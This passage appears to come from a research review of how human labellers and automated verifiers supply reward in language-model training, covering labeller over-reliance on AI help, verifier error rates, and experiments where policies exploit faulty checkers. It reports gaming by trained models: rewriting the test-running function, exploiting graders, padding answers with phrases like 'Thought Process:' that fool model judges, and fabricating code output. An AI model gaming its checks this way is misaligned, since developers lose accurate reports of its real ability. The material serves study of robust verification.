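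One experiment tested which information helps labellers by showing different groups different parts of the AI's work. On low-confidence sentences, individual labellers' accuracy was 69.3% without assistance and 73.3% with search results and selected quotations. No other form of assistance produced a statistically significant overall improvement. When the AI's verdict was correct, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without quotations and 64.0% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

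Labellers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did better when the AI was right, reaching about 85% accuracy, but significantly worse than unaided labellers when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score had a similar harmful effect, while showing a verdict alone did not significantly lower accuracy. Giving labellers two sets of AI arguments with opposite conclusions neither helped nor harmed them.

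Over-reliance on an assistant is a particular danger in RLHF because it can lead many labellers to make the same mistakes. Unaided labellers may overlook different errors, and some of those differences cancel out when a reward model learns from all their judgements. If they all follow one assistant, its errors become a consistent pattern that the policy can learn.

The benefit of assistance also depends on the labellers' skill. In a later round, after many had practised the task, unaided individual accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing evidence no longer helped significantly on the low-confidence sentences, and showing the full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made labellers less accurate. Practice may also explain some of the increase from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the first figure is based on judgements from the first round and the second on judgements from a later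 one. In the final round, sending low-confidence sentences to unaided labellers gave 90.3%.

Around three-quarters of the remaining errors were the AI's confident mistakes, which no labeller checked. The figures in the table imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it judged with higher confidence, while labellers with evidence left about 43 errors among the other 280. If a developer used this system to train a policy, training would reward false claims that the AI confidently accepts, because no labeller would check them.

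Jain and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if it matched the verdict of a second, higher-quality group of human labellers. This test cannot detect errors that both groups share. The sentences also came from ordinary Gemini answers, not from a policy trained to fool these labellers, so the accuracy figures do not measure the false-positive rate on answers from such a policy.

### What tools add to the reward model

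Better labels affect training only through the reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about that step. It trained reward models on judgements that the same labellers made under three conditions. Scores are averages on reward-model benchmarks, where the model has to pick the better answer.

| What labellers had | Reward-model score |
|---|---|
| Before adding their judgements | 71.0 |
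| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| A description of the task and guidance on judging it | 72.1 |
| The guidance, a search engine, code execution and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The labellers worked on a different set of comparisons in each condition. Reward models trained on the three sets beforehand differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first improvement of 0.4 could easily be chance. The improvement of 3.2 points with tools is harder to attribute to chance. Under the full protocol, labellers had to look up factual claims and run code, and they could not leave the decision to an AI. Because labellers received all the tools at once, the experiment does not show how much each one contributed.

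A reward model can still miss much of what experts know. Suppose that in the opening example every correct answer sounds confident, and that the reward model can detect tone but not correctness. From the original labellers, it would learn that people approve 85% of confident answers and 20% of plain ones. From experts who approve only 20% of wrong answers, it would still learn a 78% approval rate for confident answers, because most of them are correct. Confident answers would therefore earn 58 points more reward than plain ones, even though the experts gave no credit for confidence.

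Expert judgements improve a reward model only if it can detect the errors that the experts found. If it cannot, a policy can earn a high reward for answers that merely resemble those experts usually approve. Larger reward models may detect these errors better, and developers could also give the reward model the sources or test results that the experts used.

### Do expert labels change the trained policy?

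Little public evidence directly shows whether better labelling produces better models. McAleese and colleagues say that the ideal experiment would compare code written by policies trained with and without help for labellers. They considered it too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would produce better policies. They also note that critic models could introduce consistent biases that make training worse. Nathan Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that companies keep their training methods private, so outsiders cannot measure whether models behave as the instructions to labellers specified.

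The closest evidence comes from *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), which simulated unreliable supervision using small language models and people working under time limits. Direct preference optimisation on their comparisons produced models no better than those trained only to imitate examples. On several mathematics, coding and safety tasks, it worked better to use the comparisons to decide which human-written examples to replace with a model's answers, then train by imitation again. This suggests that unreliable labels can remove the benefit of preference training, but the experiment did not test whether experts would restore it.

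Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a Llama policy against one of their 8-billion-parameter reward models, and it averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks. The same policy averaged 33.2 before reinforcement learning and 31.6 after training against an older reward model of the same size. A Qwen policy averaged 40.0 before reinforcement learning, 45.9 with the older reward model and 52.3 with the new one. But the new reward model learned from 26 million comparisons, most of which people had not checked, so these results do not isolate the effect of better human labels. General chat benchmarks also cannot show whether the remaining wrong answers became easier or harder to detect.

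Wen and colleagues ran a control experiment that rewarded true correctness, which shows what a perfect checker might achieve. Expert labellers would probably bring a smaller benefit, because they make mistakes and a reward model has to learn from their judgements.

### Cost and disagreement

The code reviews took 50 minutes each. At that rate, the 64,832 comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project would have taken about 54,000 hours, or 27 years for one full-time employee. Each judgement would cost $50 at an assumed wage of $60 an hour, compared with the 50 cents that Liu, Zeng and colleagues use in an illustrative budget.

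A smaller set of careful judgements may still be better value than a larger set of less careful ones. Peak quality in Aouad and colleagues' experiments grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and √(log M) falls by only 23% when M drops from 100,000 to 1,000. Extra data can make up for random errors but not for mistakes that labellers make consistently, so expert time is most valuable where ordinary labellers share a weakness.

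Expert judgements can also guide cheaper labelling by language models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had people fully verify fewer than 500,000 comparisons, then used these as examples for language models that labelled many more. After eight rounds, a reward model trained with this human guidance scored 83.0, while one that relied on automatic filtering and labelling scored about 74. Experts can also write the criteria in advance, so that their knowledge can be applied to many answers.

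Experts also disagree, even when they are careful. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, and about 95% of the time when they discussed a comparison together. Discussion can correct a mistake, but it can also lead people to adopt a confident colleague's opinion. Collecting independent judgements before the discussion would at least show where experts were unsure.

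Questions of value may have no correct answer for an expert to check. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often give responses without having a settled opinion. When they removed the least consistent labellers from existing data, the majority view on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Selecting different labellers can therefore change what a model learns, but consistency alone does not show whose values the model should follow.

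### Answers that no expert can check

Some factual answers are also too hard for the available labellers to judge. McAleese and colleagues argued in 2024 that typical people could no longer consistently evaluate language models' output without help. They cited models' strong performance on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions that its creators call "Google-proof", meaning that a web search is not enough to answer them. Access to sources is a poor substitute for expertise on such questions, because the labeller also has to understand what the sources imply.

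If experts approve correct and wrong answers equally often, their judgements do not reward correctness. Training then mainly rewards clear or confident writing, if the experts prefer it. Experts should be able to say that they cannot judge an answer, but labelling systems often discourage this. For instance, Jain and colleagues asked labellers to avoid that option and counted it as an error.

Leaving uncheckable answers out of the reward model's training data does not solve the problem either, because the reward model will still score similar answers during reinforcement learning, using what it learned from easier ones. The developer would also have to remove the prompts that produce such answers from reinforcement learning or find another source of reward for them.

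Experts can sometimes check a difficult answer in smaller pieces. Jain and colleagues judged individual sentences partly because reliable verdicts were easier to get for sentences than for whole answers. But an answer can mislead by leaving something out or drawing a false conclusion from true statements, so someone still has to judge the whole answer.

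## Automated verifiers: what they check and how often they err

Programs can easily check some answers that experts struggle to judge. A mathematician might need an hour to follow a long solution to a competition problem, but a program can immediately compare the solution's final number with the known answer.

A verifier tests whether an answer has a stated property, whereas a reward model predicts whether people would approve of the answer. Given a prompt x, an answer y and a reference y*, such as an answer key or a set of tests, most verifiers return either a pass or a fail:

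$$V(x, y, y^*) \in \{0, 1\}$$

Researchers call training on the results of automated verifiers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). When the verifier checks only the final number, the policy gains nothing by sounding confident about a wrong answer, because the answer fails either way.

### One training step

Many RLVR projects use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). As in the SignCert-PO experiments, an answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the average for its group. Here the reward r is the verifier's verdict. The advantage of answer i is

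$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where G is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Proximal policy optimisation usually needs a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. Each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer −0.58. The update makes the two passing answers more probable and the six failing ones less probable, within a limit on how much one update can change the policy. Every word of an answer shares the same advantage, so a faulty step that precedes a correct result also becomes more probable.

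If only one of the eight passes, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. The formula uses only the verdicts, so a wrong answer that passes by mistake gets the same advantage as a correct one. If the policy cannot solve a problem and the verifier mistakenly passes one of its eight answers, that answer would get an advantage of 2.65.

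### From Tülu 3 to DeepSeek-R1

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*, a project to train openly documented models. They used RLVR as the final training stage, after imitation of examples and direct preference optimisation. The model earned a reward only when a program confirmed that its answer was correct. The training sets covered mathematics and instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit.

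For the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, preference training lowered the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 63.4% to 59.9%. The RLVR stage then raised it to 67.3%. Scores on school mathematics and on following precise instructions each rose by about one point, while the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 97.2% to 95.9%.

Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek made verifiers central to training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without first imitating worked examples. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for putting the reasoning between the required tags. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics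 competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Guo and colleagues did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found them "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". They also wanted to avoid the extra computation and complexity of retraining a reward model. They kept a KL penalty but set its strength to only 0.001, and every 400 steps they replaced the reference policy with the current one. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that keeping a policy near its starting point helps less when a fixed rule supplies the reward.

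### Matching a known answer

An answer matcher finds the final answer, often in a box that the prompt specifies, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the key. A pass shows only that the two match under the program's rules, not that the reasoning or the key is correct. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, so a random guess would pass between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

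Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a verifier's errors with two rates:

$$\rho_0 = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong}), \qquad \rho_1 = P(\text{fail} \mid \text{correct})$$

A verifier's two error rates are the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate (ρ₁). Many studies instead report recall, the share of correct answers that pass, and precision, the share of passing answers that are correct. Recall is 1 − ρ₁. Precision depends on both error rates and on the share of all answers that are correct.

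Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. For rule-based mathematics matchers, they report a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. These figures come from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, who ran three widely used matchers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. GPT-4o judged which answers were correct, and its judgements closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The table gives recall on four mathematics datasets and one general science dataset.

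| Program | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The Verl program mostly compares strings of characters, while the other two can interpret mathematical notation. But all three fail when correct answers come in many forms, as they do in the science questions. In one example, a matcher rejected 45° because the answer key gave the same angle as π/4. Huang and colleagues also found lower recall on answers from stronger models. They attribute this to stronger models solving harder problems, whose answers are more difficult to match.

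A checker's settings can matter as much as the choice of checker. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewritings. The audit also found that one checker always accepted wrong answers that were off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, as a tolerance of 0.01% would allow.

A verifier with high precision on one set of answers can have low precision on harder problems. Suppose a matcher passes 90% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. If 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, it passes 630 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, so its precision is 99%. If only 10 are correct, it passes 9 correct answers and about 20 wrong ones, so its precision is 31%.

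### Running a program's tests

For code, the verifier runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. A pass shows only that the program behaved as expected on those inputs, not that it works on others or that anyone could read or maintain it.

If a program fails on a share f of all inputs, its chance of passing n randomly chosen tests is

$$(1 - f)^n$$

A program that fails on 10% of inputs passes three random tests 73% of the time. It passes 34 random tests, the average number for an APPS problem, only 3% of the time, but a program that fails on 1% of inputs still passes all 34 about 71% of the time. Carefully chosen tests catch more faulty programs than random ones because they target unusual cases where mistakes are common.

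DeepSeek's developers had to build tests for thousands of contest problems because the contest sites do not publish theirs. They had a language model write programs that generated test inputs, then used correct human solutions to discard invalid tests. They chose tests from the remainder that exposed faults in incorrect human solutions. These tests should catch the mistakes people make, but a policy might make different ones.

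Gupta and Joshi cite several measurements of how often loose tests accept wrong programs. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using 80 times as many tests lowered models' success rates by as much as 28.9%. On MBPP, another such set, the original tests passed 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. However, researchers who inspected such programs found that only about half were wrong, so the larger set had rejected many correct programs. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

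Adding tests can replace false positives with false negatives. In the same audit of software repairs, language models wrote additional tests to close the loopholes, but 61.9% of the time these tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

### Checking a formal proof

A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and the definitions used. This is the strictest kind of verification in common use, because a valid proof covers every case rather than a sample. But the proof establishes only the formal statement. A person or model must translate the original problem into that statement, and Lean cannot check whether the translation is faithful.

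Suppose a problem asks for a proof that some property holds for every number between 3 and 5, but its formal translation says "greater than 5 and less than 3". No number meets that condition, so the statement is true whatever the property is, and a policy can prove it in a line without solving the problem. Gupta and Joshi report on an audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks. The audit listed 4,833 findings, including empty statements of this kind and others that were impossible to prove. The auditors had confirmed 398 of these by mechanical proof, so the full count is less certain.

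In another study in their review, researchers automatically translated answers into formal statements before trying to prove them. Of the answers that passed, 84.5% were correct. A matcher with a reliable key has higher precision, even though its check is much cruder.

Informal proofs are even harder to check. Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning data because it was difficult to determine whether they were correct.

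### Asking a model to judge

A language model can compare an answer with the reference when no simple rule can check it. It can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, but a pass shows only that the model judged the answer correct. A model judge is therefore similar to a reward model, except that it is given the reference and has a narrower task.

Gupta and Joshi compare a rule-based matcher with a model judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using figures from Cai and colleagues. The matcher rejected 10.4% of correct answers (false negatives) and accepted no wrong ones (false positives). The judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which made it little better on this measure than the hurried labellers in the opening example.

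Some judges err towards rejection. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics reward model accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, rather than on its general type.

Developers can combine a matcher with a judge by consulting the judge only when the matcher rejects an answer. On the Skywork-OR1 problems, adding the most accurate judge that Huang and colleagues tested raised recall from 0.88 to 0.98, while precision fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. But because an answer passes if either check accepts it, the judge can add false positives and can't remove any of the matcher's. If the two MATH-500 verifiers made unrelated errors, combining them would cut the false-negative rate to 1.7% but keep all of the judge's false positives,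 a rate of 33.6%. Precision can stay high despite such a rate when most answers in a test set are correct.

Judges also make errors that have nothing to do with mathematics. Huang and colleagues took 471 problems and replaced the answers with 13 kinds of junk, including single symbols, gibberish and assurances that the answer was correct. One 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted 77.9% of one kind. Larger judges were usually harder to fool, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics accepted 37.8% of the same kind. The most resistant judges gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning, and one of them accepted at most 1.1% of any of the six main kinds. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text can influence the verdict through the written reasoning.

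Error rates for the same judge can also differ greatly between tests. Qwen2.5-72B accepted an average of 1.2% of the junk in that experiment, but Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which it accepted an average of 66.8% of empty answers, such as a lone symbol or just an opening phrase about reasoning step by step. The studies used different questions and tricks. A developer therefore can't rely on a published error rate without testing the judge on the prompts and answers it will grade.

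### Adding verifiers to preference training

Most assistants have to answer questions both with and without checkable answers, so developers often use different rewards for different prompts. In the final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, verifiers scored mathematics, code and logic, while reward models scored general requests for helpfulness and safety. The developers trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 comparisons judged by another DeepSeek model, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers to reduce any bias towards length.

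They used the reward models only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because they had found that longer training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. In effect, they stopped early on general requests and trained for longer on the tasks with verifiers.

The table shows benchmark scores after each of four training stages.

| Benchmark | Imitation | Verifier training | More imitation | Mixed rewards |
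|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, preferred answers | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard, preferred answers | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The mixed stage greatly raised the two preference scores without lowering the scores for mathematics or programming. The preference gains are weaker evidence of quality than they look, because models rather than people judge both benchmarks. DeepSeek also used Arena-Hard's prompt format to collect the comparisons for the helpfulness model, and so trained the policy on something close to the benchmark's own judging instructions.

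GRPO can also give a tiny and possibly meaningless difference in reward-model scores as much influence as the difference between right and wrong answers, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. For example, a group with two reward-model scores of 2.01 and six of 2.00 has exactly the same advantages as one with two passes and six fails.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined verifiers for reasoning tasks with a generative reward model, a language model that writes out an assessment. It found that the verifiers resisted reward hacking best. The generative reward model came next when it compared answers with a known correct one, and did worst when it compared them with the best of several answers sampled from an earlier version of the model being trained.

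The order fits the idea that resistance to hacking depends on having a trustworthy reference. However, verifiers suit prompts with definite answers, while sampled references are for prompts that may have none, so the ranking could partly reflect differences between the prompts. Shen and colleagues also chose training prompts that were difficult for the model and less prone to hacking, and prioritized mathematics and programming early in training. They report that these changes substantially improved performance at two model sizes.

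Such a system protects against reward hacking only on prompts that its verifiers cover. For other prompts, such as requests for advice, a model that predicts human approval still sets the reward, with the weaknesses described earlier.

### Can a verifiable reward be hacked?

Some researchers have claimed that automated verifiers cannot be hacked. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 survey in which Srivastava and Aggarwal say that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) effectively eliminates reward hacking, because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Gupta and Joshi also cite PRIME, a 2025 method whose developers describe exact matching as unhackable.

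The claim is partly right, because an elegant style or a confident tone cannot make a faulty program compile or change the number in an answer key. The near-perfect precision of answer matchers supports this, at least for ordinary answers to problems that the model often solves.

But the argument also requires that every passing answer be one the developer wants. Gupta and Joshi describe a test of logical reasoning where models had to find a rule that explained some labelled examples. The checker worked as designed, but it tested only whether the predicted labels were right, not whether the model had found a rule, so models could pass by listing the labels. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

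The claim also assumes that the policy cannot tamper with the verifier. In the LeetCode experiments described earlier, the policy learned to replace the function that ran the tests. A policy that works with files and other tools may have many more opportunities to tamper. In a test of 13 leading models on tasks involving tools, the share of attempts that exploited the grading program ranged from 0% to 22.3% across models.

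Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, whether a verifier is hackable depends on what the developer wants, which explains why the dispute persists. If the developer wants only the correct number, an exact match with a reliable key ranks answers just as true quality does, so the verifier can't be hacked. But the same verifier is hackable if the developer also wants sound reasoning, because a lucky guess earns full reward. "Verifiable" describes the property the program checks, which is often only part of what the developer wants.

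A verifier with a low error rate may still err more often during training. Almost all of these rates were measured on fixed sets of answers, but a policy can learn to produce more of the answers that the verifier wrongly accepts.

### Qualities without a verifier

DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning data included about 80,000 prompts in mathematics, code, science and logic, and 66,000 general ones for tasks such as creative writing, editing and role-play. Guo and colleagues had no answer key or test for the general prompts, and they acknowledge that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. Where they lacked a reliable reward, they relied on examples prepared with human help and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

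Training a model on checkable tasks does not necessarily improve its performance on other tasks. When verifier training raised DeepSeek's AIME score by 15 points, its AlpacaEval score rose by 5.7 points and its Arena-Hard score fell by 3.8. In *Tülu 3*, the RLVR stage raised the largest model's AlpacaEval score by only 1.6 points. These benchmarks are imperfect measures of usefulness, but the results give little reason to think that learning to solve equations also makes a model better at giving advice.

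Programs can check some features of open-ended writing. DeepSeek's developers rewarded the policy for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language, because earlier versions had mixed English and Chinese. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. A program could also check that a letter of condolence is under 150 words, is in English and names the person who died. A cold or tactless letter could pass all these checks, because none tests its tone, whether it says the right things or whether it would comfort the reader.

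## When training finds the verifier's mistakes

Two verifiers with the same error rate can affect training very differently, depending on whether the policy can learn to cause the errors.

### Random errors weaken the signal

An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the answer is correct, and on nothing else about the prompt or the answer. Let a be the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate, which the previous section wrote as ρ₀ and ρ₁. A wrong answer passes with probability a and a correct one with probability 1 − b. If r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward, as Cai and colleagues show, is

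$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = a + (1 - a - b)\,r^*$$

Every answer receives the same a, so subtracting the group's average removes it. What is left is the signal from a perfect verifier multiplied by

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

If a verifier has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, it rewards 10% of wrong answers and 80% of correct ones. J, the difference between these two rates, is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. The average update still points in the right direction but is 30% smaller than it would be with a perfect verifier. If J is zero, correct answers are no more likely to pass than wrong ones, and if J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

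GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the factor somewhat. In this example, if one answer in eight is correct, the factor for a large group is about 0.59.

A weaker signal mostly slows learning, but with a KL penalty it also lowers the final accuracy. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β), compared with exp(1/β) for a perfect verifier. Suppose 10% of answers are correct at the start and β is 0.5. A perfect verifier would raise that to 45%, but one with J = 0.7 would raise it to only 31%, even with longer training.

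### Errors that the policy can trigger

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and also any answer that contains the phrase "a quick check confirms this". At the start of training, 10% of wrong answers contain the phrase, so the false-positive rate is 10% and J is 0.9. This verifier looks better than the one with random errors.

But training would spread the phrase, just as it would favour citing the obscure theorem that fooled the experts in the earlier example. Once every answer contains the phrase, the false-positive rate is 100% and J is zero. If half the answers were correct throughout training, the pass rate would rise from 55% to 100% with no gain in accuracy. Learning would then stop because every answer would earn the same reward.

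Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They conclude from their review that exploitability affects the outcome more than the error rate does.

The clearest evidence comes from errors that researchers planted in the verifier. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can always compute the right answer, so they could track true accuracy while training on a faulty verifier. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a correct verifier.

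Gupta and Joshi report a set of runs in which the verifier passed any answer containing a chosen word. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and ended at 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% when training used a correct verifier.

The two words came with different habits. Policies trained on "Certainly" put the word at the start of mostly sound working. Policies trained on "python" wrote code and then made up its output instead of doing the sum, so rewarding the word rewarded wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage:

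$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

S_t is the set of answers containing trigger t, and A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give. If half of a group's answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1. C is then 0.5 if three of the four answers with the trigger are correct, and −1 if all four are wrong.

Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Those with a positive one led to a plateau, because the policy could keep reasoning correctly but soon had no training signal to improve. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage could spread along with correct answers and also cause a plateau, while rare phrases with a negative one faded. According to Gupta and Joshi, a trigger that fired only half the time had too low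 a conditional advantage for the policy to exploit it.

The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a set distance of the right number. Its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off. Egashira and colleagues then made the verifier accept errors on only one side of the right number, which halved the range. This stricter verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, yet training ended worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that one-sided errors push a policy towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

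False negatives did less lasting harm, even when they were extremely common. One verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first almost no correct answer passed. The Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo policy learned to insert repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, though late. This recovery requires that some correct answers pass. If a verifier rejected every answer to some type of question, the policy would have no signal to learn from on those questions.

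Those experiments used small models, one kind of arithmetic and planted errors, but policies have found similar triggers in real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe training a policy against a language-model judge that approved generic openings to a chain of reasoning. By the end, 94.26% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

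### Why other experiments found noise tolerable

Several studies have found verifier errors almost harmless. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues reversed the reward on 40% of questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned the reward and correct ones didn't. Although J was only 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. When they reversed the reward on half of the questions, J was zero and the model learned nothing. Plesner and colleagues trained on programming problems and reversed the rewards for entire groups of answers. With up to 15% of groups reversed, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the run without noise.

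Zhu and Kang, by contrast, concluded that noisy data is destructive. They replaced reference answers with wrong ones that a model had produced. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the references and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

The studies involved different kinds of error. Lv and Plesner chose at random which rewards to reverse, so nothing in an answer could cause a reversal. Zhu and Kang's verifier consistently rewarded particular mistakes that the model already tended to make. Egashira and colleagues' triggers went further, because one habit could earn a reward on every question. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the apparent contradictions disappear once you account for the type of error.

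Random noise still lowers performance. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of individual rewards instead of whole groups, performance fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Rad and colleagues compared two verifiers with J = 0.3 on code generation. The policy scored 20.8 with clean training, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, so even for random errors, J does not fully determine the loss in performance. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of between 0.2 and 30.7 points in runs with a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, conditions under which a weaker signal should lower final accuracy. Restoring a standard limit on the size of each update recovered about 6 points.

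How well training tolerates verifier errors also depends on the policy. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the evidence for tolerance may not carry over well to other models.

### Weak tests for programs

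A weak software test accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error does not average out. But a wrong program that passes the tests for one problem rarely passes the tests for another.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such tests affect training. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 problems from MBPP, changing only the tests that supplied the reward. One version used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang ran each version five times and set the main comparison and its threshold in advance.

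Policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward. On held-out problems scored with the larger test sets, they were 0.20 points behind, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on that gap. Both versions improved on the starting model. The weak tests inflated the reward without measurably harming average ability.

Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model already made rather than teaching it new ones. Among answers that passed the original tests, the share that failed the larger sets hardly changed, from 14.5% early in training to 15.2% late. These false positives should have become more common if the policies had been learning to exploit the tests. The untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output. On the most affected problem, all 55 wrong programs that earned a reward were different, so the policy had not settled on one trick.

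Weak tests are still risky. As the previous section noted, about half of the false positives were genuinely wrong programs. On held-out problems whose original tests were weak, policies trained on the original tests finished 1.60 points behind the others. That result is tentative because five problems accounted for 60% of the difference, and the difference did not replicate cleanly with two other models. The main result also covers only small models and 400 training steps. A more capable policy might find a weakness that many of the test sets share.

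### Mistakes shared across prompts

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) varied how many problems shared a weakness in the verifier while keeping the false-positive rate fixed. They trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer. In some runs each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others all 64 shared the same one.

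Under the formula for the optimum with a KL penalty, this should make no difference, because answers with equal rewards keep the same ratio. But one set of parameters produces the answers to all 64 problems, so an update for one problem changes the answers to the others. Training on a problem where the verifier accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on every problem, and training on a problem where the verifier rejects it makes it less likely.

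Before training, an average of 12.8% of the accepted answers to each problem were wrong. That share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer passed on only one problem, and rose to 16.0% when the same wrong answer passed on all of them. Accuracy ended at 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing the error no longer mattered.

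The rise to 16.0% is less certain than the difference between the two cases. The ten runs with a fully shared error ended between 2% and 56%, with a median of 11%, below the starting level. With larger updates, the shared error became more common in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

Under simplifying assumptions, Li and colleagues show that sharing between prompts makes an error more common if the fraction of prompts on which the verifier accepts it exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. If the policy passes half the time, an error accepted on 75% of prompts tends to spread, and one accepted on 25% tends to fade. The pass rate rises during training, so an error can spread early and fade later. In a real model, a prompt also has more influence on whether an error spreads if the model often makes the error there or if updates for that prompt strongly affect the others.

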